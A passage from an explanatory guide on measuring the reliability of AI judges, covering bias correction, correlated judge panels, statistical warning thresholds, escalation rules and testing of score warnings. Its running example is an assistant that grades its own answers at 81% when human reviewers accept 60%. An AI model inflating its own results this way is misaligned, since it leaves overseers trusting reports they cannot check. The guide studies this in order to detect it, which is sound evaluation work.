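Without human verdicts, comparing a judge with a second judge is a poor way to set the limits, because the corrected score then contains every error in the second judge's score, including those the two judges share. If the example's team treated the second judge's verdicts as correct, it would estimate the assistant's sensitivity at 0.93 and its specificity at 0.47. Correcting the 81% with those rates gives exactly 70%, the second judge's raw score.

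### Separating quality from a judge's preferences

Judges that compare two answers often prefer the more elaborate one. A common remedy is to fit a model in which an answer's appeal to the judge is its quality plus a bonus for elaboration, and then to subtract the bonus. In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed that comparisons alone cannot separate the two. The model is:

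appeal = θ + c × x

Here θ is the answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and c is the bonus. Suppose the judge's choices imply an appeal of 5 for an elaborate answer and 4 for a plain one. The elaborate answer is better if c is 0 (5 to 4), but the plain answer is better if c is 2 (4 to 3). Both values of c predict the same choices in every possible comparison.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing c and refitting the qualities did not affect how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. In practice, the method sets c by assuming that elaboration is unrelated to real quality. Where they had made this true by design, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. On news summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the correction reduced the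 share of best answers found from 52% to 43%.

They propose a test for deciding whether to apply the correction. The team collects a few trusted comparisons and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 trusted comparisons, the test approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but those trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful approvals could still be as high as 6%. The test is cautious. Even with 40 trusted comparisons, it approved the correction in only 59% of trials where elaboration was unrelated to quality.

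The trusted comparisons can come from people or from a stronger judge, but a stronger judge may share the preference for elaborate answers. Its comparisons would then match the uncorrected ranking better than the corrected one, and the test would lead the team to reject a correction it needs.

Xu and colleagues also describe a way to measure the bonus with no trusted comparisons. The team writes each answer in a plain and an elaborate version with the same content and has the judge compare them. The quality is the same, so any consistent preference must come from the bonus or from the order of the answers, which the team can check by swapping them. In Xu and colleagues' own check, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time. This method can expose a preference that every available judge shares, which neither disagreement nor Dawid–Skene can do. It works only for preferences the team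 thinks to test, and it assumes people would find the two versions equally good.

A judge without such preferences can still miss real mistakes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that how stable a judge is under irrelevant changes does not limit how well it notices relevant ones, or vice versa. A team could test how well a judge notices mistakes by inserting known errors into answers and counting how many it catches, though planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves.

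### Why more judges add little

A panel of judges is much less informative than its size suggests if the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

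k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the same correlation would limit the result to about 2.6.

Agreement among all nine judges was therefore weak evidence that they were right. They agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, but would have been wrong on only about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items were probably ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

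The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team without human verdicts doesn't know which judge is best, so it can't choose to rely on that one alone. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, found a larger benefit from using a panel. Its 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each one alone.

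Using judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated, but the size of the effect varies. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a smaller difference, 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

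An audit from July 2026 by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gives a formula for how accurate a majority vote will be. It treats the chance q that a verdict is right as varying from item to item:

q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between votes' errors. The panel's accuracy is the probability that more than half of its votes are right, averaged over all values of q. If each vote is 80% accurate, a majority of five is right 80.7% of the time when ρ is 0.7, compared with 94.2% when the errors are independent.

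Yang and colleagues tested the formula by asking the same judge several times, with some randomness in its replies. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The formula's predictions were typically within 1 percentage point of the real results, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 8 or 9 points. Panels of different models also did worse than predicted under independence.

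### What repeated runs of one judge show

If a judge passes an answer in one run and fails it in the next, one of those verdicts must be wrong. A judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts is therefore at most 95% accurate on average over the two runs. Like comparing two judges, comparing two runs can't reveal the mistakes they share.

Qwen 3 8B was one of the consistent but position-biased judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Its reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992, but its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.41. Swapping the order of the two answers revealed more than repeating the test, since it changed 18.9% of the verdicts. At most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right, so the judge's average accuracy over the two orders could be no higher than about 91%. That limit is still well above the 81% of verdicts that matched people's when ties were excluded.

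Choosing the more consistent of two judges can mean choosing the less reliable one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of responses the same score in all three runs, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. But Llama's scores agreed less with human scores, and on mathematics the two had almost no correlation (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen).

Consistency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's replies. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an essay-scoring study, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Lowering it to zero barely changed how strict or lenient the judges were. Averaging repeated runs also reduces the variation but leaves the bias, which the study describes as sharpening "a biased estimate". A team can therefore make its judge look more consistent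 by lowering the temperature, without bringing its scores any closer to what people would give.

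## Deciding when a score needs a warning and what it should say

A reliability warning tells readers that a score may not reflect human judgement, and why. The team has to base it on what they know about the grading, because the example assistant's own verdicts don't show that its 81% should be 60%. If the team stored only the percentage, they have no basis for a warning.

### What to store with a score

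The team should store the details of each verdict as well as the totals, because a single "human-reviewed" flag on the whole score would be true whether humans had given one verdict or 10,000.

| What to store | In the example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave each verdict | The assistant (10,000) and people (100) | A model did the grading |
| Count and share of human verdicts | 100, or 1% of answers | Too little human checking |
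| How the team chose the answers people checked | At random, 1% chance each | A skewed sample |
| Date of each human verdict, and the version of the assistant that wrote the answer | Current version | Verdicts that describe an older assistant |
| The judge's exact version and instructions | Unchanged since the human check | Error rates that no longer apply |
| Relation between judge and evaluated model | Same model | Self-assessment |

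The last row needs more than a yes or no because judges can also favor answers from other models in their family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrects judges that compare two answers, sorts the comparisons by whether the judge's model family wrote neither answer, only the first, only the second, or both. The paper proves that its method can give a tighter limit on a bias when the affected group of answers is known. Recording how the judge is related to the model that wrote each answer can therefore help a team correct a score as well as label it.

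Missing details should also trigger a warning. If nobody recorded how the team picked the 100 answers, the dashboard should show that the selection method is unknown and not present the sample as random.

Statistics Canada's *2021 Census Data Quality Guidelines* explain that the agency presents the non-response rate with each census table. It also publishes imputation rates for individual questions, which show how often it filled in an answer that a household didn't give. A model's verdict similarly stands in for a missing human one, so the share of verdicts that came from a model should be reported next to the score.

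### When statistical agencies withhold a number

The US National Center for Health Statistics publishes thousands of percentages, often with no room for their margins of error, so it needs an automatic rule for which ones to print. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out that rule:

1. Withhold the percentage if the sample, or the effective sample after allowing for the survey's design, is below 30.
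2. Otherwise, calculate a 95% interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is slightly cautious. Withhold the percentage if the interval is 0.30 wide or more.
3. If the width is between 0.05 and 0.30, also withhold the percentage if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate itself.
4. Send it to a reviewer if the sample contains no cases, or nothing but cases. For complex surveys, do the same if there are fewer than eight degrees of freedom, which means the margin of error is itself uncertain.

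The National Center for Health Statistics' own publications must explain in a footnote why a number is missing or flagged. Analysts can still print an unreliable number in a report that examines each estimate individually, but they have to justify it and mark it. For analysts of the agency's nutrition survey, *Reliability of Estimates* describes these rules as one set of guidelines they may consider.

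Statistics Canada bases its warnings on the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard error divided by the estimate. Its *Quality level guidelines based on the CV of a particular estimate* set three bands. An estimate with a CV of up to 16.5% needs no warning. An estimate with a CV from 16.6% to 33.3% is "marginal" and gets a letter M and a caution. Above 33.3%, the agency recommends not releasing the estimate, and anyone who releases it anyway must add a letter U and a notice that includes the sentence "Conclusions based on these data will be unreliable and, most likely, invalid." This version requires a sample of more than five, while an archived version, *Quality level guidelines*, requires at least 30.

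The two agencies' rules can give different results for the same score. The table shows the results for four scores from the example, including one for which people check only 30 answers and accept 18.

| Score | Interval width | US rule | Coefficient of variation | Canadian band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81%, from 10,000 self-verdicts | 0.015 | Print | 0.5% | Acceptable |
| 60%, from 100 human verdicts | 0.20 | Print | 8% | Acceptable |
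| 60%, from 30 human verdicts | 0.37 | Withhold | 15% | Acceptable |
| 60%, Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.40 | Withhold | 17% | Marginal |

The 81%, the only wrong score in the table, passes both rules because they test only for sampling error. Parker and colleagues note that their standards do not address measurement error, the kind a lenient judge introduces. If a team applied either rule to raw scores, every score would pass as long as the judge had graded enough answers.

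The coefficient of variation also depends on whether the team reports correct or incorrect answers. If people accept 95 of 100 answers, the same evidence gives 2% for "95% correct" but 44% for "5% incorrect". The US rule has the same problem in its third step and would withhold the 5%. In such cases the agency prints the larger percentage, with a footnote that the smaller one may be unreliable. An AI team should do this too, since its readers may care more about the failures.

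Letter codes are a poor model for score warnings because a reader who learns a code from one table can misread it in another. Statistics Canada, for example, has used E for three different ranges of the coefficient of variation: 16.6% to 33.3% on an archived page of health data, 25% to 34.9% in its *Quality indicators*, also archived, and anything above 35% in travel survey tables for the third quarter of 2024.

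### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is a condition that makes the warning appear. These are the main candidates, with illustrative thresholds.

| Trigger | Threshold | In the example | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of human verdicts | Below 30 | 100 | No |
| Interval width, raw score | 0.30 or more | 0.015 | No |
| Interval width, human pass rate | 0.30 or more | 0.20 | No |
| Lower bound of J | Below 0.20 | 0.19 | Yes |
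| Self-graded share of an uncorrected score | Above zero | 100% | Yes |
| Judge changed since the human check | Any change | None | No |

The number of answers people have checked is the easiest trigger to program, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. A judge that passed answers at random would clear the threshold of 30 once people had checked 100 answers, while a judge that passed 14 of 15 right answers and failed 9 of 10 wrong ones would fall short with 25, even though its J would be 0.83 ± 0.22. The count also doesn't show how many of the checked answers were right or wrong. If people had accepted 95 of the 100, the team would have only five wrong answers to estimate specificity from, and with the same error rates, J would be 0.35 ± 0.43.

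The effective sample size is a better count, and the US rule also uses it. The Rogan–Gladen estimate in the example uses 100 human verdicts but is only as precise as an estimate from 23, so it fails a minimum of 30.

Interval width is useful only if the interval accounts for the judge's mistakes, which the interval around the raw score does not. The interval around the human pass rate is safe to use, and a limit on its width is stricter than a minimum count of human verdicts. At a pass rate of 60%, people have to check about 45 answers to bring the width below 0.30.

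The lower bound of J depends on both the quality of the judge and the amount of human checking. In the example, J is 0.35 ± 0.16, so its lower bound is 0.19, which triggers the warning if the floor is 0.20. With about 16 more human verdicts at the same error rates, the lower bound would clear the floor and the warning would no longer appear, even though the 81% score would still be 21 points too high.

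A team can therefore use the floor to decide whether a judge is good enough to help with a corrected score, but not to approve a raw one. Fiedler's results show the same limit. In biology, a floor of 0.20 would have triggered a warning for both judges on Gemma 3's answers, where the lower bounds were −0.06 and 0.03. In maths, it would have triggered no warnings, because all the lower bounds were between 0.30 and 0.58. Yet the raw maths scores put Gemma 3 about 4 or 5 points behind a model that was practically tied with it, and the intervals for that gap excluded zero. Fiedler calls J and the difference in J "warning signals rather than acceptance criteria".

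Setting any threshold above zero for the self-graded share of a pooled score requires a guess about the judge's bias. With a bias of 21 points, that share would have to be below 10% to keep the error under 2 points. Whether to warn should also depend on whether the team has applied a correction, since a PPI++ estimate uses thousands of self-verdicts without being biased by them.

Any change to the judge should trigger the warning, because the team can easily clear it by having the new judge regrade answers people have already checked. Drift alarms can catch changes the provider doesn't announce.

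Because the triggers detect different faults, a rule should use them in order:

1. If the score contains uncorrected model verdicts, don't use it as the headline. Estimate the human pass rate instead.
2. If that estimate has an effective sample size below 30 or an interval at least 0.30 wide, withhold it.
3. If the lower bound of J is below 0.20, leave the judge out of the estimate.
4. If the judge has changed or a record is missing, label any result that depends on it provisional.

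In the example, the first step rules out the 81% score. The 100 human verdicts pass the second step, and the third step excludes the judge. The team can publish 60%, with an interval of 50% to 70% and a warning about the assistant's own grade. The thresholds are conventions, and a team deciding whether to release a medical product could reasonably set stricter ones.

### Showing, labeling or withholding the score

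The mildest response is to print the score with its interval. This suits the 60% score, whose only known problem is a small sample. But it would make the 81% score look more trustworthy, because its interval, 80% to 82%, is narrow.

A "provisional" label suits a score that the team expects to settle soon. One example is the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, who reported how models rank their own answers before physicians had finished reviewing them. The label should include the condition for removing it, such as "until reviewers have checked 100 answers from the new version". Otherwise, a team can leave a score provisional for years while people keep using it.

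Only withholding a score stops readers from using it, but withholding also removes information. If the team wanted a pass rate for each of ten medical specialties and had ten human verdicts in each, it would have to withhold all ten rates under the US rule. Parker and colleagues suggest planning for this by merging subgroups or years. The team could merge the specialties into two groups with 50 verdicts each, which would be enough at a pass rate near 60%.

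Withholding a self-graded score costs less, because the team can usually print an estimate from its human verdicts instead.

### Escalating single answers

A team can also decide answer by answer whether to trust the judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this with a guarantee. The judge compares two answers and gives a confidence in its choice, and the system accepts only choices above a cut-off. The user sets the agreement with people that those choices must reach, such as 90%, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, such as 10%. The system then finds the cut-off from a calibration set:

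1. Start with a strict cut-off and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. With a 10% risk, this is the highest rate that would still give so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
3. If the bound is within the allowed rate, lower the cut-off slightly and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cut-off that passed.

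Testing many cut-offs and picking the best would let luck into the choice. Because the order is fixed and the search stops at the first failure, Jung and colleagues can prove that the chosen cut-off meets the target with at least the promised probability. (The argument relies on disagreement tending to rise as the cut-off falls.)

Suppose the target is 90% agreement and 60 checked comparisons lie above the cut-off. The cut-off passes with two disagreements, which put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at 8.6%, but fails with three, which raise it to 10.8%. Even with no disagreements, a cut-off needs at least 22 checked comparisons above it to pass, so a small calibration set can fail at the first step. Jung and colleagues mostly used calibration sets of 500.

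The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence is inaccurate, but if the confidence is uninformative, the system accepts very few verdicts. To accept more, Jung and colleagues estimate confidence with a method called Simulated Annotators. They take a few example judgements from each of, say, five people and prompt the judge once with each person's examples. They then average the probabilities the judge gives to each answer. The higher average is the confidence, so it is low when the simulated people disagree.

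On AlpacaEval, a test of chat assistants, this cut the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 points to 9.5. Most of the improvement apparently had little to do with real people's preferences, because even examples with random labels cut the gap to 11.3 points.

When a judge's confidence is too low, the system passes the comparison to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. It does not send the comparison to a person, so a team that wants human review has to add that step.

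*Trust or Escalate* reports how many comparisons the system could judge in data from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. In a second test, the calibration set contained none of the models being evaluated.

| Target agreement with people | Judged | Judged, unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 55.4% |
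| 90% | 48.1% | 31.8% |

The system met its 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the allowed 10% risk of missing it. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value met the target in 0.1% of the splits. The system also tended to leave out comparisons that divide people. Human reviewers agreed with the majority 82% of the time on the comparisons it left out and 90% of the time on the ones it judged.

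The results for unfamiliar models are encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the calibration set comes from the same source as the new comparisons. Fiedler and Jiapeng Li both found judges whose error rates varied widely from one model to another.

For the example's team, the main obstacle is the amount of human checking. If a similar system left 36.8% of the 10,000 answers without a verdict, people would have to check 3,680. The guarantee also covers agreement with people, not the pass rate. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of the answers it graded and all its mistakes were answers it wrongly passed, the pass rate for those answers would be 10 percentage points too high. Jung and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers and left scores for single answers to future work.

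Escalating doubtful answers to a person makes more sense when each answer matters individually, for example when someone can read a medical reply before a patient sees it. If the team only needs a single overall score, it would learn more by having people check a random sample of answers.

### Whether readers heed a notice

Experiments on public health information suggest that people respond to warnings about weak evidence and treat the absence of a warning as a good sign. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. Everyone read an estimate of how many people with COVID-19 would die, and some also read that the quality of the evidence was high, low or uncertain.

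The third experiment compared all three notices. Saying that the quality was low reduced trust by 0.31 standard deviations and people's stated willingness to base decisions on the number by 0.28. Saying that the quality "could be high or could be low" reduced that willingness by 0.29. These effects are modest. Saying that the quality was high made no significant difference to either measure.

Readers may therefore trust an unlabeled 81% about as much as one with a "high quality" badge. They also became about as cautious when the quality of the evidence was uncertain as when it was weak, which supports showing a notice when records are missing.

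Giving a reason for the low rating, such as a lack of data, did not make the notice more effective. The effects were slightly smaller with a reason, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A warning should still include the reason so the team knows what to fix.

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* covers two earlier experiments in which 2,140 people in the US saw a graphic about eye protection. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, a "low quality" label reduced trust in both experiments but reduced people's intention to wear eye protection in only one, so a reader can distrust a number and still act on it.

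Holst (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, compared ways of reporting uncertainty. In parallel trials, 543 people in the US and 452 in Norway read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summary described the uncertainty in plain language, in the formal terms of GRADE (a standard system for rating medical evidence), or not at all. Half of the versions also gave a margin of error.

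| Version, without a margin of error | Understood how sure to be, US | Understood how sure to be, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about uncertainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language helped in the two trials combined, while the results for the formal wording were inconclusive. Even with plain language, many readers misunderstood.

The margin of error was even harder to understand. Of the 504 people who saw one, 73% misinterpreted it. Adding it to the plain wording also made some readers too doubtful, and the share with the right level of confidence fell from 37% to 28% in the US and from 53% to 37% in Norway.

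The notices also affected what people said they would do. Of the Norwegians who saw no statement of uncertainty, 23% said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases. The figure was about 19 points lower among those who saw a plain-language statement without a margin of error. In the US, there were clear reductions, of about 21 points, only when the summary gave both a statement about uncertainty and a margin of error.

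These experiments measured the stated intentions of members of the public reading about a pandemic. A product manager under pressure to release a new version may react differently to a notice on a dashboard. The results still favor stating the conclusion in plain words rather than relying on an interval to convey it.

### What a report should disclose

Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for reports that use a model judge:

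1. Say what the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected. If corrected, name the method.
2. Distinguish a claim about one model from a comparison between models, because a comparison needs further checks.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and say whether each model has its own. Sharing one needs a justification.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of chance variation they cover.
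5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
7. If these figures look bad, weaken the claim.

The seventh point matters because a team with several estimates may be tempted to publish the most flattering one. The list doesn't cover who the human reviewers were, when they worked, or whether the judge is related to the evaluated model. A team should add these details from its own records.

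Two evaluations from 2026 whose main results rest on model verdicts show how much disclosure varies. Hisada and colleagues disclose enough about *JHealthBench-L* for a reader to work out that there were about 111 judge verdicts for every item the physicians checked and that some of the grading was self-assessment. They also report how often the physicians agreed with each other.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a simpler check, against one expert's labels on 320 responses. That is more than ten times the usual minimum of 30, but with only one expert, we can't tell how often another would have disagreed.

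### A bad warning and a good one

A team could put this on the example's dashboard:

> 81% correct. This evaluation is AI-assisted and may contain inaccuracies.

The notice is true, but it would be equally true of a score that was off by half a point. It leaves the wrong number as the headline score. Readers can't tell from "AI-assisted" that the assistant graded itself, nor can they tell whether the score is too high or too low, or what to do about it.

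Suppose nurses checked the 100 answers in November 2026. A better version would be:

> Nurses would accept about 60% of these answers (likely between 50% and 70%). The assistant gave itself 81%, which is probably much too high. In November 2026, nurses checked 100 of the 10,000 answers, chosen at random, and rejected 40. The assistant had passed 24 of those 40. Its 81% score is not reliable enough for approving a release or comparing versions.

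This version starts with the number readers should use and identifies whose standard the score reflects. It states plainly that 81% is too high, so readers don't need to understand the range to know that. The count of 24 out of 40 shows the judge's fault without the terms "specificity" or "Youden's J", which belong in the linked details with the judge's version and its intervals.

If the dashboard has room for only one line, "60% accepted by nurses (100 checked)" is enough. The team can leave out the 81%.

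## Testing whether the warning works

The notice on the example's dashboard depends on a four-step rule and the records behind it. A mistake in either could make the dashboard show the 81% without the notice. The team should start with the easiest tests, which need only invented records, since the hardest one needs a few hundred readers.

### Fixed cases for the rule

A fixed case is an invented record with a known right output. The team writes down that output before running the program, and reruns every case whenever someone edits the rule. Unless the table shows otherwise, each case has 10,000 self-verdicts, and people have judged 100 randomly chosen answers from the current version and accepted 60.

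| Case | Expected output |
|---|---|
| The example unchanged | 60% (50% to 70%), judge left out |
| No human verdicts | Withhold the score and state that nobody has checked the answers |
| 29 checked, 28 accepted | Withhold |
| 30 checked, 29 accepted | Publish 97% (83% to 99%) |
| 31 checked, 30 accepted | Publish 97% |
| 100 checked, all accepted | Publish 100% (96% to 100%), mark specificity "not measurable", leave the judge out and alert a reviewer |
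| All 100 verdicts describe the previous version | Withhold, as if nobody had checked |
| The 100 "human" verdicts are copies of the assistant's own | Reject the records and withhold |
| Judge's version missing | Publish 60%, and label anything that uses the judge provisional |

The three cases around the threshold of 30 have high pass rates because, at a pass rate of 60%, their intervals would be too wide and the rule would withhold all three. The test would then not reveal whether a programmer had typed "30 or fewer" instead of "fewer than 30".

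When people accept everything, specificity is zero divided by zero. Many programs store the result as NaN ("not a number") and treat the comparison "NaN < 0.20" as false, so the rule would keep a judge whose specificity nobody has measured. The programmer can avoid this by writing the rule to keep a judge only if its lower bound is at least 0.20.

The copied verdicts are the most dangerous case, because they pass all four steps of the rule. The judge appears to agree with people on every answer, J is 1, and the dashboard shows 81% as a human-checked score. The team needs a separate check on who the reviewer was and how closely the two sets of verdicts match. Even two graders with a 95% chance of agreeing on each answer would agree on all 100 only about 0.6% of the time.

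Partial copying is harder to catch. *Build an expert judge*, on Google's Chrome for Developers site, suggests saving time by having a model draft the labels and experts correct them. This may be fine for tuning a judge, but people who see a model's verdict first tend to move toward it. The record should show whether the reviewer saw a draft, and the rule should not count a corrected draft as an independent human verdict.

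### Following the warning out of the program

A correct warning is useless if it disappears when someone copies the score into a spreadsheet. Arawjo's evalstats package is tested end to end for a similar reason. Arawjo notes that methods that work separately can still fail in combination. Arawjo also found that two industry evaluation tools, Weave and promptfoo, did not report uncertainty, so a team that exports scores to such a tool may have no field for the warning.

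A separate test should check how averages handle withheld scores. Suppose three products have scores of 60%, 70% and "withheld". If the export leaves the third cell blank, a spreadsheet will show an average of 65% with no sign that a score is missing. If the export writes a zero, the average will be 43%. The correct output is a notice that one of the three scores is missing.

The program should recalculate the overall score from the stored verdicts and never average the scores of the parts. Copying a warning from the parts to the whole isn't enough either. For example, ten human verdicts are too few to score one medical specialty, but with ten such specialties the team can publish an overall score from the 100 verdicts combined, weighted if the specialties differ in size.

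To test a dashboard, the team can add a fake score with an unusual value, such as 83.47%, and mark it as withheld. The team then searches for that value everywhere scores appear, including charts, emails, phone layouts and the file that an automatic release check reads, since any match means the withheld score has leaked.

### Simulating a known truth

Fixed cases show that the program follows the rule. They don't show whether the rule gives good results when the sample is unlucky, which takes a simulation:

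1. Choose a true pass rate θ, a sensitivity and a specificity. Lee and colleagues used the same set-up for their estimators.
2. Generate 10,000 answers and the judge's verdicts on them.
3. Draw 100 answers at random and reveal their true verdicts.
4. Run the whole pipeline and record the interval and any warning.
5. Repeat a few thousand times, then change the settings and start again.

Interval coverage is the share of runs in which the interval contains θ. To measure the false alarm rate and detection rate, the team must first define what counts as a fault. The rule demotes every uncorrected self-grade, so that step needs no simulation. But the example's notice also includes the claim that 81% is "probably much too high". Suppose the program adds such a claim whenever the raw score falls outside the 95% interval around the human pass rate. We can then calculate how often the claim would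 appear for a true pass rate of 60% and a sensitivity of 0.95.

| Self-grade's true error | Specificity | 30 human verdicts | 100 human verdicts | 400 human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 0.80 | 10% | 18% | 56% |
| 10 points | 0.675 | 29% | 62% | 99% |
| 21 points | 0.40 | 82% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The top row shows the false alarm rate, and the other rows show detection rates. With 100 human verdicts, the team will almost certainly notice an error as large as the example's but will usually miss a 5-point error. If no claim appears, the dashboard should not label the self-grade as confirmed.

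A simulation also shows that the rule is unstable when the lower bound of J is close to the floor. In the example, the bound is 0.19 and the floor is 0.20. If the team drew another 100 answers with the same mix of right and wrong, the rule would leave the judge out about 55% of the time, so two teams with the same assistant could easily get opposite results. The instability does little harm here because the judge adds little precision either way, but a change in the result from one month to the next means little.

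The limit on interval width can also inflate published scores, because the interval is widest when people accept half of the answers. With 45 human verdicts and the cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, the rule publishes the score if people accept 27 answers and withholds it if they accept 26. When the true rate is 60%, it publishes in 57% of samples, and those published scores average about 65% because the rule has filtered out most of the low results. A fixed minimum of 50 human verdicts would avoid this, because the interval is then narrower than 0.30 however many answers people accept.

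Simulations usually assume that human reviewers make no mistakes, but real reviewers do. Suppose each reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 14% of answers, the rate implied by how often Hisada and colleagues' physicians disagreed. A true pass rate of 60% would then look like 57%. The interval would contain 60% in about 91% of runs with 100 verdicts but only about 56% of runs with 1,000, because more verdicts narrow the interval around 57%.

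### How many clean runs are enough

The team needs 59 test runs on scores known to be sound, all without a false alarm, to claim with 95% confidence that the warning's false alarm rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n runs would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. Thirty runs without a false alarm support only a claim that the rate is below about 10%.

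| False alarms seen | Runs needed to claim a rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Li's drift test had 2 false alarms in 60 runs and would have needed about twice as many runs to support this claim. The team must also set the number of runs in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding runs until the results look good enough.

A simulated run takes almost no compute, so the team can do thousands of them. The count of 59 matters more for tests on real scores. A team that produces one score a week would need more than a year of clean weeks, and the assistant would probably change several times during that period. The same arithmetic applies to detection: the warning must catch 59 planted faults out of 59 before the team can claim a detection rate above 95%.

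### Planting faults in real data

In a simple simulation, the judge makes mistakes at random, but real judges make more mistakes on some topics or on longer answers. To include such patterns, the team can take a dataset that people have marked in full, hide all but 100 of their verdicts, run the pipeline and compare its output with the hidden verdicts. It can repeat this with many different sets of 100, but the repeats share one dataset and one judge, so 59 repeats without a failure are weak evidence about other datasets.

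The team can also swap in a lenient judge. One with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would be no more lenient than most judges in the study of feedback on students' programs. It would raise the example's raw score from 81% to about 88% and lower J to 0.21. With 100 human verdicts, the lower bound on J would typically be about 0.07, so the rule should exclude this judge in nearly every run. The team should try the swap twice, once updating the judge's recorded version and once leaving it unchanged to imitate an unannounced change.

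The team can add a third kind of fault to the answers. If it rewrites 1,000 of the assistant's 6,000 right answers to make them wrong, the true pass rate falls from 60% to 50%. The self-grade falls only from 81% to 77.5%, assuming the assistant's grading error rates stay the same. A fresh human sample should show the wider gap between the self-grade and the true pass rate.

Planted faults are a poor test if they are easier to spot than natural ones. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, inserts failures of a chosen type and severity into real coding sessions. A model edits the sessions under instructions to keep them realistic, and a filter drops any that seem implausible. Varying the severity is useful because a warning may catch severe failures but miss ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research also measures how far a judge's severity scores are from the intended ones, which matters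 if, for example, every score above 8 triggers a review. A judge that ranked all the failures correctly but scored each one three points too low would fail to trigger most of those reviews.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool, built at the research organization RAND, that generates altered answers for testing judges. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting a response so that it clearly breaks the marking scheme. The verdict should stay the same when the tool adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the text, or changes its length but not its content. The tool also submits identical copies of answers, writes new answers for each level of a rating scale, and edits records of an AI agent's actions so that they break or satisfy the criteria.

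The test used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected score. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful.

| Alteration | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
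| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Meaning reversed | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

On FORTRESS, the judges gave the right verdict on only half of the responses whose meaning had changed. No judge did well on everything, but Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS, and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 per point of accuracy.

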